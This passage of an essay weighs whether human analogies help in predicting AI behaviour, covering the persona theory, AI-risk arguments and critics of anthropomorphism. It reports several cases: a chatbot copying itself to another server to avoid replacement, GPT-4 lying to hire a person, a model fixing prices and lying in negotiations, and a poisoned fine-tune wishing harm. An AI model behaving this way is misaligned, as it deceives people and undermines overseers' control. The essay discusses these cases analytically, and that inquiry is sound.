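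This is a good reason not to infer that an AI is angry from its angry words, but it is a weaker objection to predicting that the AI will behave as an angry person would. An actress who plays a drunk all evening will knock over glasses as a drunk would, and the bar staff can predict this without knowing that she is sober. Similarly, if an AI system keeps playing a human-like character, predicting that it will act like a human can be right whatever is going on inside it.

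Much then depends on whether the system will stay in character. Yudkowsky and Soares think the system behind the character "isn't very human-like at all". Marks and colleagues are unsure and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", a tentacled alien that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. They think more extensive training in the second stage may give models goals that don't come from any character.

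The theory does explain some surprising results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code for simple tasks, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the code was the same but the prompts asked for it to be insecure. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. A person who writes insecure code without being asked is probably careless or malicious, and the model seems to have learned to play such a person. Here, reasoning about the AI as if it were human gives the right prediction.

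In other cases, a human-like expectation fails. Language models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to play a competent character but lacks the skill. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory harder to refute, because it could account for almost any inhuman behavior.

Some of the characters a model draws on aren't human. Researchers once wrote the beginning of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, stopping mid-sentence where a secret goal would come next. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that the second stage of training encouraged this goal, and think the model took it from familiar depictions of AI.

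This complicates Yudkowsky's example of Agent Smith. In 2008, there was no particular reason to expect a machine to feel disgust at humanity. But a model that learns from human writing has probably processed a lot of text about *The Matrix*, so it could learn to act out that disgust. Forecasters now have a reason to expect such behavior, but the scriptwriters didn't, so their reasoning is no better.

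### Borrowing only the dangerous traits

The 2025 forum post *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* defends human analogies on different grounds. Humans are goal-directed, unpredictable, sometimes deceptive, and dangerous in proportion to their abilities. People who study AI risk worry about the same traits in AI, so the post tentatively suggests that thinking of AI as human-like could help the public see the danger. It makes an important exception for the instincts that make most people fairly harmless to one another, which AI probably lacks.

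It is hard to decide which human traits to expect in an AI. To know that deception carries over to AI and kindness doesn't, a forecaster needs a theory of where each trait comes from. Once they have one, comparing AI with humans adds little evidence. The comparison may still help explain the conclusion to other people, but they may expect kindness to carry over too, since Myers and Everett's participants expected a smarter AI to be more moral. One commenter on the post also warns that people who fall in love with human-like chatbots may become less able to see the risks.

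### Are the arguments for AI risk themselves anthropomorphic?

Some critics make Yudkowsky's accusation against people who share his concerns. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that almost all scenarios of AI domination assume that AIs will have unified drives like ours. He partly blames the word "goal", because an animal's goals come with a sense of self and an impulse to survive, while a program's are narrow targets that depend on context. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, a critique of Bostrom's 2014 book, similarly calls many of its premises "profoundly anthropomorphic".

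Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) criticizes two popular examples. The historian Yuval Noah Harari often describes how GPT-4 hired a person to solve a visual puzzle for it and lied about having poor eyesight. He leaves out that researchers had told it to hire someone, and had given it an account and a false name. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers planned to replace it. He concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". In the transcripts that Quanta Magazine cites, the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs. (Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic document about Claude 4, so he may have had a different test in mind.)

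The criticism of these stories is fair, because listeners who aren't told about the instructions will naturally imagine that the machine had a human desire to survive. But the main argument for AI risk doesn't need such a desire. Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realize that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. In the *Resources for Chapter 3* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that by "wants" they mean that an AI reliably steers towards certain outcomes, whether or not it has feelings. The chess computer Deep Blue "wanted" to win only in this sense. The Quillette article concedes that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on hatred or feelings either.

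It is still an open question whether AIs will pursue their goals so relentlessly. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people don't. Someone who goes to get you coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the world's resources. She is also predicting AI behavior from human behavior, so by Yudkowsky's standard she needs a further argument. The persona theory could provide one, because an assistant that learned its habits from human writing might fetch coffee much as a person would. It might also learn bad habits. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated business to maximize profits, the model fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations.

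The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo raises the deeper objection that an AI could care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, which has to keep maintaining itself or fall apart. Quanta Magazine concludes that survival would have to be the AI's most basic goal, not a subgoal. But Deep Blue protected its king without caring about it, and an AI might resist shutdown in the same way, even if Di Paolo is right about what caring requires.

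Quanta Magazine also reports that current AI systems show no evidence of desires of their own. This is too strong if "desire" only means behaving as though one wants something. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to like, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Continuing the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty versions of this test, the same model usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds before its second stage of training. Anthropic's training presumably produced the preference, but the message contained no instruction to act on it.

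Critics who look for anthropomorphism everywhere can make the opposite error, mechanomorphism. Yudkowsky and Soares find this error in an argument for AI risk, too, in which an AI carries out its task until it destroys humanity, never knowing that people wanted something else. They reply that an AI good at predicting the world would know what people wanted, and that the danger is that it wouldn't care.

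Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him and doubted that a machine could write a novel or poetry. In 1996, the computer Deep Blue surprised him by sacrificing a pawn, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the rematch a year later. They think he had expected a computer to play like a human without intuition or imagination, but Deep Blue found such moves by searching enormous numbers of positions. They see his mistake as a kind of anthropomorphism because he assumed that the human way of playing good chess was the only one.

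The Quillette article makes a similar assumption when it doubts that a machine without feelings could value novelty or make genuine discoveries. It points out that humans use feelings to judge what is valuable, but this doesn't show that a machine would need feelings to do so.
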